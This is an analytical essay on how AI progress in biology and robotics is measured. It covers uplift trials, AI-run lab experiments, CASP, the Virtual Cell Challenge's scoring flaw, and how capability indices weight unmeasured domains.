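Studies of written work find more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners without them, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The two studies measured success differently, so their ratios aren't strictly comparable. But more uplift on written work makes sense, because a beginner can copy a correct answer into a test but still has to do the pipetting by hand. Even on written tasks, beginners with AI did worse than the models alone, so they must sometimes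 have failed to get a good answer from the model or rejected one it gave.

Experienced biologists may benefit more, since they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. In a written planning exercise described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI, compared with 0.37 using only the internet. There seems to be no equivalent wet-lab trial with experienced biologists.

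There also appears to be no public randomised wet-lab trial with 2026 models. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes in cloning, though the best one in Benchling's written tests produced a working plan only 27% of the time. They might not help more with the parts of the job that beginners learned from videos. Repeating the trial with the same tasks and a new group without AI would show whether uplift is growing and whether the tasks have become easier for other reasons, such as better materials.

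### When experts or robots do the physical work

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported laboratory experiments in which no beginner had to carry out the AI's suggestions. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 improved a cloning protocol. Its *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes work with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) reports tests of new proteins, and its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announces a discovery in viral DNA.

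| Experiment | What the AI did | Who did the physical work | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Proposed changes to a protocol and revised them after seeing results | Scientists | The standard protocol | 79 times as efficient |
| Protein production | Designed experiments and interpreted the data | Ginkgo's robots | The lowest cost previously recorded | $422 per gram, down from $698 |
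| Protein design | Designed proteins to attach to 15 targets, using specialised models | Two outside laboratories | The typical success rate in such projects, 10–15% | 23–35% of designs worked |
| Enzyme search | Searched DNA databases for unusual enzymes | Anthropic's scientists | The weeks or months Anthropic says an expert would need | One candidate system in 21 hours |

OpenAI did the cloning work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity startup. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), scientists ran each protocol GPT-5 suggested and gave it the results, and GPT-5 then proposed another. Cloning efficiency usually means the number of correct bacterial colonies from a given amount of DNA. A scientist who needs one plasmid needs only one correct colony, so going from 10 to 790 would change little, but a 79-fold gain could save a great deal of material for someone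 making thousands of variants. The comparison with the standard protocol also doesn't show how much the same scientists could have improved that protocol without GPT-5.

In the Ginkgo experiment, the task was to make protein using the contents of broken-open cells instead of living cells. The test protein glows, so a machine can measure the amount from its brightness. R&D World reports 36,000 reactions over six months, about 200 a day, with minimal human intervention. The robots handled the liquids, kept the reactions warm and measured the light.

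SynBioBeta gives the previous cost as $698 per gram, so $422 is a saving of 40%. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, protein per litre also rose by 27%. If both figures use the same baseline, the mixture became about 23% cheaper per litre, and the rest of the saving came from the higher yield.

This comparison can't separate GPT-5's contribution from the robots'. An ordinary search program might also have found a cheaper recipe in 36,000 attempts. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the results measurable but the limitations significant. For example, the headline cost is for a single protein, and a recipe tuned to that protein may work less well for others.

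The protein designs are a better basis for tracking progress. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, and the models had to design small proteins that would do the same. The models got detailed instructions and a lot of computing time, but no scientific guidance after they started. Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience then made and tested the designs. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 worked, and at least one worked for 14 of the 15 target proteins.

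The typical rate of 10–15% comes from a public database of other people's designs, so easier targets could explain part of the improvement. A more direct comparison uses a single target, RBX1, a protein from a public competition run by Adaptyv Bio. On RBX1, 40% of Claude Mythos Preview's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of the entrants', though some entrants may have had far less computing time. Results also varied widely between targets, and all 90 designs for one bacterial protein failed.

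Two models attempted the same 13 targets under the same conditions. Mythos Preview succeeded with 26.7% of its designs and Claude Opus 4.8 with 22.6%. With 390 designs per model, the four-point gap could be due to chance. Even so, later models could attempt the same targets, and an outside laboratory could test their designs in the same way. Anthropic has published the prompts and the data, which makes the test easier to repeat, but later models may learn from the successful designs. Adding new targets to the old ones would help reveal whether they had.

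### The enzyme dispute

Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that about 950 Claude agents found more than 200,000 of these enzymes, selected about 3,500 systems for closer study and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside one enzyme's gene. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted into a gene-editing tool.

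People did all the laboratory work. They found that the repeats are copied into a series of short RNAs, which makes it more likely that the repeats have a function, though nobody yet knows what it is. Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026) notes that the enzyme was already known and that the apparent discovery was the arrangement around it. The findings had not been peer reviewed.

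Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had already found the same system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement. He says the group used the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its AI found by itself. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis to Claude.

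Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the system, that Claude had not trained on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre does not claim to have proof that the company used his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says a more plausible explanation is that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

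Even if Mestre's group found the system first, Anthropic's agents could have found it independently, since his description was unpublished. The discovery would then be less original than Anthropic thought, but still good evidence of what the agents can do. It would be much weaker evidence if training data or instructions pointed them towards the answer. Giving the same prompt and public databases to another developer's model, with training data that ended before the announcement, could help settle this. If that model found the same system, Mestre's uploads to Claude would no longer be needed to explain the result. Publishing the agents' full instructions and logs would also show how much direction they had.

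The outside scientists quoted by Scripps News disagree about how much autonomy the search shows. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks that asking a model to judge for itself what is interesting in the data is a real change. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and thinks AI is good at searching for a needle in a haystack when experts direct it. The setup suits that strength, because 20 candidates can be very useful to experts even if 19 lead nowhere.

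### Why these results don't conflict

A beginner in Hong and colleagues' trial had to choose the right materials, carry out every step and notice when something had gone wrong. The scientists working with GPT-5 started from a protocol that already worked and had the skill to test the model's suggestions properly. A bad suggestion wasted one of their experiments, whereas a beginner could lose a week to one without finding out why.

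The experiments also measured different things. The trial counted how many people succeeded, while the cloning and Ginkgo experiments reported the best recipe from many attempts. Suppose each suggestion from a model has a 5% chance of improving a protocol. Someone who can test only one suggestion will probably see no improvement, but a laboratory that tests 100 independent suggestions has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one.

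Newer models explain some of the difference, particularly for the protein designs, but probably not most of it. GPT-5, which improved the cloning protocol, was also available in the last sessions of the beginners' trial. The same model could therefore help a student modestly and a company with robots a great deal, so no single figure for "uplift in biology" would describe both.

### Automated laboratories

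Ginkgo's robots don't need the general dexterity that household robots lack. An automated laboratory keeps its liquids in standard containers at known positions, so a machine can repeat the same movement thousands of times. Warehouse picking became reliable partly for the same reason.

Laboratory robots remove part of the manual bottleneck. Suppose one round of an experiment takes ten days, with two for planning and analysis, four for handling materials and four for waiting while cells grow. If AI reduced the planning and analysis to almost nothing, the round would still take eight days. If robots also cut the handling to one day, it would take five. Neither AI nor robots would shorten the wait, but robots can run many experiments during it.

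Adaptyv Bio expects future systems to combine general models that plan the work, specialised models that design molecules and automated laboratories that test them. Anthropic is also investing in ways for AI agents to operate physical devices safely. But Yuval Elani of Imperial College London, quoted by Scripps News, thinks robots aren't close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Each view seems reasonable for some experiments. Existing machines can test thousands of similar mixtures, but a scientist investigating an unknown enzyme may need a new procedure every week. Better robot manipulation would widen the range of experiments that AI could run, even if language models stopped improving.

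Automated laboratories could also make wet-lab progress easier to measure. A new model, an older model and an ordinary search program could each start from the same recipe and have 1,000 reactions in which to improve it, using the same batches of materials. Comparing their results would show how much the new model added. Repeating the test every year with new models would produce a series of laboratory results, though only for work that the robots can already do.

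## Specialised biological models and their separate tests

Besides language models, AI in biology includes specialised models such as AlphaFold. These have their own tests, and overall figures for AI progress rarely include the results. Protein structure prediction has one of the best long-running tests in any field of AI. Predicting how cells respond to genetic changes is a newer problem, and in 2025 entrants in its main contest found ways to raise their scores without improving their predictions.

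### Why the indices leave these models out

A specialised model usually accepts one kind of input. AlphaFold takes a protein's sequence of amino acids, the chemical units that make up its chain, and predicts the positions of its atoms. A model of cell responses takes measurements of each gene's activity, plus the name of a gene to switch off, and predicts the new measurements. Neither can attempt a mathematics problem or a multiple-choice biology question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* notes that such models can't easily accept new kinds of information, even about their own subject, without new software or more training.

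The ECI leaves out a lot of work because specialised models almost never have the four usable scores it requires. The database behind Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* contains 1,196 models.

### How CASP keeps the answers secret

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has taken place every two years since 1994. Scientists working out a protein's structure know its sequence well before they publish the structure. In that interval, CASP gives the sequence to anyone who wants to predict the structure. Once the deadline has passed and the experimental structure is available, independent assessors measure how close each prediction came to it.

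More than 100 research groups usually enter CASP. Under its rules (CASP, 2026), assessors can't compete in the part they assess, entrants can't contact assessors directly, and a group that doesn't describe its method gets no recognition.

One standard score, GDT_TS, comes from laying the predicted chain over the real one as closely as possible. If P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, then

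GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of a small atom. A prediction with 60%, 80%, 90% and 100% of its amino acids within these distances scores 82.5. One that gets the general shape right but is imprecise in the details might have 20%, 40%, 70% and 90%, and score 55.

### From AlphaFold to a plateau

In CASP's 2020 round, AlphaFold 2 and similar methods predicted the structures of many single proteins about as accurately as experiments, a huge jump in accuracy. In 2022, predictions of complexes, in which several molecules fit together, improved greatly. Results from the 2024 round, CASP16, suggested a plateau.

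For single proteins, progress has plateaued mostly because accuracy is already near its ceiling. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that predictors got the overall fold right for every target. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, find almost no room left to improve predictions of the main chain's path.

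According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30% of the protein complexes were very difficult to predict, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. Many of these involved an antibody attached to the molecule it binds. AlphaFold relies heavily on comparing related sequences from many species, because two positions that change together through evolution probably touch. An antibody develops within one animal's body, often in weeks, so there is no record of the two evolving together. Deep learning also did no better than older methods on most RNA and DNA structures, and both approaches failed badly when no similar structure was known.

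The 2026 round, CASP17, concentrated on these weaknesses and gave immune complexes their own category. Mao and Yang (2026) write in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and chooses among their results. But first place doesn't show whether the plateau has ended, because the winner on immune complexes could have got 30% of them right or 80%.

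### Why CASP is a good model for tracking progress

CASP tests models on unpublished structures, which they cannot have memorised, so it largely avoids the contamination that affects written biology tests. New targets every round also prevent developers from tuning a system to old ones. Where possible, the assessors apply the previous round's criteria as well as any new ones, so that a change in scoring isn't mistaken for a change in ability. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, 2025) explains that CASP still includes single proteins partly to check whether predictions are as close to experimental results as they can be.

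Because each round uses new targets, some rounds are harder than others. CASP17 deliberately sought difficult proteins, so average scores could have fallen even if every method had improved. Running an unchanged older program on each round's targets would correct for this, just as rerunning π0.5 would on a robot benchmark. CASP is already close to doing this, since a group called MassiveFold supplies large sets of AlphaFold-based predictions in the second stage. If every round included the same version of AlphaFold, readers could see how much better the best new methods were.

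CASP also depends on scientists continuing to solve structures by experiment, and they have continued even though good predictions are now free. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, find that the rate of experimental work hardly changed after researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures in July 2021.

### Language models that predict structures

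OpenAI has also tested several generations of its language models on structure prediction, without giving them access to specialised models or the internet. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明* (2026) gives their average TM-scores, which measure structural similarity from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 generally means that two structures have the same overall fold.

| Model | Average TM-score |
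|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6.2 | 0.26 |
| OpenAI's internal research model | 0.38 |
| ESMFold2, a specialised model | 0.93 |

Two unrelated proteins typically score about 0.17, so GPT-5.6 was doing no better than chance. The later models improved quickly but remained far behind.

Systems that take both kinds of test could link specialised models to the ECI, but a single score for general ability makes little sense for a system with only one ability. If structure prediction were treated as an ordinary benchmark with a slope of 0.1, these scores would put ESMFold2, which can't read a sentence, about 36 points above GPT-6.2, or more than two years of progress at the recent rate.

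The boundary between language models and specialised biological models may also disappear. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained a chat model to predict protein structures from its own internal representations, and it roughly matched SimpleFold, a specialised model. A sudden jump in a language model's folding score could therefore come from protein-specific training, with no change in its other abilities.

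### Predicting how cells respond

Researchers study what genes do by reducing the activity of one gene and measuring how thousands of others change. In Perturb-seq, they do this for many genes at once and measure the effects in individual cells. A model that predicted the results could save many experiments and would be especially useful for rare or diseased cells that don't grow well outside the body.

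In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared deep-learning models for this task with deliberately simple linear baselines, and none of the models did better. One baseline predicted the effect of changing two genes by adding their separate effects, so it couldn't predict any interaction between them.

A simple prediction can score well because many genetic changes cause much the same response. Suppose biologists switch off genes X, Y and Z in turn and measure five others. Each change stresses the cell, which raises gene 1 and lowers gene 2, and each also has one effect of its own:

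| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 | Gene 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X switched off | +4 | −4 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Y switched off | +4 | −4 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Z switched off | +4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Average response | +4 | −4 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Predicting the average response every time gives an error of 0.8 per gene, compared with 2.2 for predicting no change. The prediction also has a high correlation, 0.92, with each true response. But it is the same whichever of the three genes is switched off, so it can't help a biologist choose which one to switch off to raise gene 4.

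Another model might get genes 3, 4 and 5 exactly right but exaggerate the stress response to +6.5 and −6.5. Its error would be 1.0, so it would rank below the average response, even though the biologist would get the right answer from its predictions.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, used three measures to score entries in its first Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025. Entrants predicted the effects of reducing genes' activity in human embryonic stem cells. The full dataset, including the training data, covered 300 genes and about 300,000 cells. The first score was the average error, and the second measured whether a model identified the right set of changed genes. The third, the perturbation discrimination score, measured whether each prediction was closer to the true response for that gene than to the responses for other genes. A model that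 predicted the average response every time would do no better than chance on this third score.

Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all models did worse than the baseline on average error. The rules didn't penalise them for this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two scores.

The discrimination score had a weakness of its own. It added up the absolute differences between predicted and true changes, which made it sensitive to the size of the predictions. If p is the predicted change in a gene, t is the true change and k is a large multiplier, then

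|kp − t| = k|p| − sign(p) × t.

The term k|p| is the same whichever true response the prediction is compared with, so only the predicted direction affects the ranking. Suppose switching off X changes two genes by +4 and −4, and switching off Y changes both by +1. A model predicts +1 and −0.5 for X. The total difference is 6.5 from X's true response and 1.5 from Y's, so the prediction is wrongly matched to Y. Multiplying the prediction by 100 gives +100 and −50, which differs from X's response by 142 and from Y's by 150. The prediction now counts as a correct match for X, although the predicted changes are far larger than the true ones.

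Entrants noticed that they could inflate their scores. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025), a blog post written shortly before the deadline, describes simple transformations that multiplied scores several times over and sometimes made random data outscore the top models. The third-place team scaled its predictions to do well on the discrimination score. Arc Institute replies that scaling wasn't enough to win, because teams still needed real biological information to identify the changed genes. That is probably true of the final winners, but a score is a poor measure of progress if random data can beat the top models on it.

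Tricks of this kind don't fully explain why simple methods did well. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how a type of model dating from 1970 led a contest of more than 1,200 teams for a while and finished 15th. The winners, from BioMap Research, found that AI alone didn't consistently beat statistical baselines on two of the three scores. They gave their model each gene's average activity and how often it had changed in the training experiments, information similar to that in the average response. Arc Institute still saw clear improvement in distinguishing responses and finding changed genes.

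Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) sets a harder task. Entrants get no special training set and must use measurements of undisturbed cells to predict responses in six cell lines, three of which are held back for the final test. The final ranking combines six measures, which should make it harder to win by exploiting one. Scores from 2025 and 2026 can't be compared because both the task and the scoring have changed. Running the 2025 winning models on the new cells would provide a way to compare the two years.

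### Which system should get the credit

Biologists can now use specialised models through a language-model agent. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex using biological design tools based on a researcher's general directions. If the results improve, the agent, the tool or both may have improved.

In OpenAI's protein design work, GPT-6.2 wrote code that produced shapes for small proteins meant to attach to five targets. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), the specialised model SolubleMPNN then proposed amino-acid sequences, and other specialised models helped choose which proteins to make. Of 322 candidates, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, 18 of them to the same target. GPT-6.2 deserves credit for the shapes, but the 10.9% success rate also depended on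 the specialised models. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that Joy Jiao, OpenAI's head of life sciences research, told Nature that specialised systems are still necessary for key stages.

Testing every combination of old and new parts would divide the credit more precisely. Here are some invented success rates:

| | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 10% | 20% |
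| New agent | 15% | 40% |

Replacing both the agent and the tool adds 30 percentage points. The new agent adds 5 points with the old tool but 20 with the new one, perhaps because it can use features that the old agent couldn't. Averaging these two gains credits the agent with 12.5 points and leaves 17.5 for the tool. This is a reasonable convention, but 15 of the 30 points appear only when both parts are new, and there is no basis in the data for assigning them to either one.

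A biologist choosing what to use needs only the 40%. Evaluators measuring progress in language models should keep the tools fixed and change the agent, and those measuring progress in tools should do the reverse. Otherwise a better version of AlphaFold could raise every agent's score and be mistaken for a general advance in language models.

Scores on protein structure prediction can also depend heavily on access to databases. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on CASP16's targets without letting them use other neural networks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, had an average GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of known sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it couldn't. With the databases, agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins that had a close match among known structures, but scored less than half as well as AlphaFold 3 on proteins without any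 match. Much of the higher score therefore came from finding and adapting earlier experimental work, which is a useful skill but won't help much with a really new protein. The test also wasn't blind in the way CASP is, because the targets came from a contest two years earlier.

### What acknowledgements in preprints measure

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that 17% of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledge using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold. This is good evidence that biologists now routinely use language models. It doesn't show that the models are nearly as capable as specialised tools, because a paper counts the same whether a scientist used a chatbot to correct grammar or to find a disease gene.

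Use of a model can also grow while its ability stays the same. Biologists could cite AlphaFold more every year just because more of them had heard of it, even though predictions of single proteins have had little room to improve since 2020.

Acknowledgements are also an unreliable measure of use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) covers a study of more than 75,000 papers, of which only 76 declared the use of AI writing tools. Of the papers suspected of using them, only about one in 40 disclosed it. If the stigma around AI use fades or more journals require disclosure, acknowledgements will rise even if scientists work as before. Sorting them by what the model did, such as editing, programming or analysing data, would make them more informative.

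An advance in capability can change some kinds of work much more than others. Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased after AlphaFold's predictions became available, but they found no evidence so far that early-stage drug development had begun to target those proteins.

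## How unmeasured progress changes the estimate of the overall trend

An index that leaves out robots and most of biology can misstate how capable AI is, how fast it is improving, or whether the improvement has sped up. Any one of these errors can occur without the others. For example, if robots were far behind language models but improving at the same pace, an index without robots would overstate AI's average ability but measure its growth correctly.

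The most serious error may be missing a change in the pace of progress. Some researchers expect AI to improve much faster once it can do AI research, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists detecting such an acceleration as one use of its method. Epoch AI also considers trends in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) very useful for detecting one.

### A worked example

Suppose an index covers domains that gain 15 points a year and deserve 70% of the weight in an overall average. An unmeasured domain, which could be manipulation, gains 5 points a year and deserves the other 30%. Average growth is then

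0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12 points a year,

so the index overstates it by 3. After three years, the unmeasured domain speeds up to 15 points a year as well:

| | Index (measured domains only) | Unmeasured domain | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After 3 years | 145 | 115 | 136 |
| After 6 years | 190 | 160 | 181 |

Average growth has risen by a quarter, from 12 points a year to 15. The index does not show this increase because it rises by 15 points a year both before and after the change. Its growth rate is now correct, but its level is still 9 points too high.

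More generally, if the unmeasured domain has weight w and gains u points a year while the measured domains gain m, the index overstates growth by

w(m − u).

The index understates average growth if the unmeasured domain is improving faster than the measured ones. If that domain improved by 25 points a year, for example, average growth would be 18 points a year, 3 more than the index shows.

An index can also show progress accelerating when overall progress has slowed slightly. Suppose developers move staff and computing power from robots to software, so that growth in the measured domains rises from 15 points a year to 17 and progress in the unmeasured one stops. Average growth across all the domains then falls from 12 points a year to 11.9.

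### The choice of scale and weights

The example assumes that a point of progress in robotics is equivalent to a point in software. Current data can't establish this, because hardly any system has been tested on both. In the ECI's formula, doubling the ability of every robot policy and the difficulty of every robot benchmark, while halving the benchmarks' slopes, would leave every predicted score unchanged. The invented 5 points a year could therefore just as well be 10, which would make the average 13.5.

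Real results are also hard to convert to ECI points, because nobody knows which slope a robot test should have on the ECI's scale. On RoboDojo's physical tasks, π0.5 had about nine times π0's odds of success, and Physical Intelligence released the two policies about six months apart. That would be a gain of about 10 points with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, or about 27 with WeirdML's slope of 0.08. Either would be faster than the ECI's recent pace, but π0 had too few successes for a reliable estimate.

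Even among language models, the scale depends on assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this assumption matters when progress changes pace. If progress slowed while new benchmarks became better at separating similar models, the index might keep rising steadily, and the two effects could be distinguished only by relying on the assumed curve.

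The 70% and 30% weights are also choices, and could reflect hours of work, wages or importance to a particular risk. Epoch AI notes that, by some measures, people could do about 35% of the tasks in the US economy remotely. If the measured domains had a weight of 35% and everything else grew at the slower rate, average growth would be 8.5 points a year instead of 12. The later speed-up would then add 6.5 points a year, and the index would still not capture any of it.

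An index that doesn't state weights for its subjects still weights them implicitly. In the ECI, a subject with many benchmarks has more influence than one with few, regardless of its importance outside the index, and robotic manipulation has a weight of zero.

### Whether the indices miss large gains

Epoch AI acknowledges that the ECI is poorly suited to specialised models, which is one reason to think indices understate progress. The clearest example is AlphaFold 2, which transformed protein structure prediction in 2020 but would not have changed an index of language models. In robotics, the best score on RoboLab tripled within months in 2026 without affecting the ECI.

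The strongest version of the argument is that people who rely on the indices would probably learn late if AI became widely useful in a field without comparable tests. AI became widely useful for conversation, and then for programming, when it could make a reasonable attempt at almost any request of that kind. Epoch AI recommends tracking the areas where the next such change might come, including physical industries, though its example is a model guiding a technician, not a robot doing the repair.

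An index that misses some gains can still overstate the average rate of progress. It would do so if robots improved a great deal every year but more slowly than software. Similarly, a protein-structure component would have jumped in 2020 with AlphaFold and then risen very little for single proteins, so including it today might lower the measured rate.

### Whether tests favour what AI does well

METR gives the main argument for the opposite bias. Because developers can easily train on benchmark tasks, METR expects these to be easier for AI than real work in the same domain. It doesn't know whether time horizons on the two kinds of task differ by a constant factor or grow at different rates. If a model's horizon on real tasks is always a tenth of its horizon on benchmark tasks, the benchmark overstates the horizon but gives the correct doubling time. If that ratio widens every year, the benchmark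 also overstates the growth rate.

The usual design of reasoning benchmarks unintentionally excludes physical work. Epoch AI describes these benchmarks as text-only tasks with easily graded answers that human experts can do within several hours. Folding a shirt isn't a text task, and growing cells takes too long. METR also points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, depend mostly on skills that its chosen benchmarks don't test.

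Measuring progress in a single favourable domain can be misleading. Epoch AI cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu suggesting that a time horizon based on chess would have reached hours or days in the early 1990s. The conversion from chess ratings to time is speculative, but the comparison is fair because nobody could have used those chess programs for other work that takes a person an hour.

There is also a selection effect in the other direction. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests that benchmarks may attract attention when the top models do badly on them, which would make AI look less capable than it is. Both effects could operate at once. Benchmark designers have good reason to choose tasks that today's models fail and next year's might pass, because a test that no model will ever pass isn't informative. A collection of such tests would start with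 low scores and show fast growth, so selection probably distorts the apparent rate of progress more than the apparent level of capability.

### Whether scores rise together

If AI models improve at everything together, leaving out a domain should have little effect on the estimate of the overall trend. Epoch AI's data support that premise for tests taken on a screen. It calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two benchmarks and equal 1 when the orders are identical. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI uses this agreement to justify summarising AI's ability in one number, though it doesn't claim that the number covers robots.

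Principal component analysis gives a similar result. It finds the weighted sum of scores, called the first component, that captures the most variation between models. On the 39 benchmarks behind an earlier version of the ECI, the first component captured about half the variation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it captured 90% on five well-known benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. The lower figure is probably the better guide to AI in general because it comes from a much broader set of tests.

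A correlation between two domains can show that the same systems tend to do well in both, but not that the domains improve at the same speed. In the worked example, both domains improve every year, so successive systems rank in the same order in each, and the rank correlation is 1. The index still gets the level and the growth rate wrong, and then fails to show the acceleration.

The long span between model releases also inflates these correlations. The METR results in Epoch AI's analysis cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Krakauer adds that language models learn from overlapping internet data and that their developers work towards known benchmarks, so the scores could correlate without a shared underlying ability.

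Comparing models from a shorter period reduces the effect of time, but few models have all the necessary scores. Krakauer found that the first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models released after reasoning systems arrived in September 2024. Krakauer interprets the fall as a sign of growing specialisation. That may be right, but four models can produce at most three components, so the first would capture at least a third of the variation even if the scores were unrelated.

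### Two explanations for the correlation

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately. Scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund all the improvements at once.

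There is some evidence for each. Epoch AI reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, although developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. Models also do nearly as well on large programming projects in uncommon languages as in common ones. Both results suggest that skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks, as they would in the deep world.

The contingent explanation gets support from a smaller pattern that Epoch AI calls "Claudiness". After removing the general component, Epoch AI found a second one that favours models good at doing computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, which fits the company's focus on programming. The second component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't treat it as strong evidence. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised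 training data a better sign that separate skills need separate work.

If the correlation is deep, better language and vision models should produce better robot policies with little extra effort. If it is contingent, it reflects companies' decisions to improve many screen-based skills together, and it would extend to manipulation only if they also paid for robot data. Such data are scarce and expensive, so in that case there is no reason to assume that manipulation will improve along with screen-based skills.

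### Testing the correlation on robots

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to directly testing whether general ability carries over to movement. They turned nine vision-language models, which handle images and text, into robot policies by adding the same small component to each, which made up less than 1% of the policy's parameters. They trained every policy the same way and tested it on three simulated benchmarks. If general ability carried over, the models that were best at answering questions about images should have made the best policies.

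Zhang and colleagues found a general correlation on CALVIN, but no apparent correlation on SimplerEnv or the long tasks from LIBERO. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last on CALVIN and first on SimplerEnv.

Models that score higher on one of the two robot tests tend to score lower on the other. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between published CALVIN and SimplerEnv scores is about −0.65, compared with Epoch AI's median of +0.73 for screen-based benchmarks. This doesn't prove that the two kinds of skill conflict. SimplerEnv had only 96 attempts per model, and six of the nine models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The models also cover a narrower range than those in Epoch AI's data, which tends to lower correlations. Still, the result gives little reason to assume that robot scores follow scores on written tests.

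Zhang and colleagues also trained models on written questions about robots and space. One model improved by about 20% at pointing to locations in images, but the policy built from it was no better at moving objects. None of the seven kinds of extra training led to a better policy than the original model did. Scores on questions about robots may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a robot will act.

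The main obstacle seems to be vision. Freezing the part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that processes images, so that robot training couldn't change it, lowered the average number of CALVIN tasks completed in a row from 4.1 to 2.8. Freezing the part that represents words made much less difference. A model apparently needs somewhat different visual information to pick up a cup than to describe one.

General training still helps robots. Policies trained from scratch, without a vision-language model, did very poorly on CALVIN and SimplerEnv. The results suggest that general ability is a necessary starting point and that most of the differences beyond it come from robot-specific work. Zhang and colleagues used no physical robots, so the relationship between general ability and performance could be stronger or weaker on real ones.

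Training for movement can also damage other abilities. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, tested policies on 50 simulated tasks and warn that training on robot actions can erode the original model's general reasoning. In an extreme example from *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), π0 scored near zero on questions about images and text and tended to repeat a meaningless fragment of a word, while GPT-5 had the most exact matches. An index that gives each system a single ability score would have to rate π0 very low, even if it folded laundry well.

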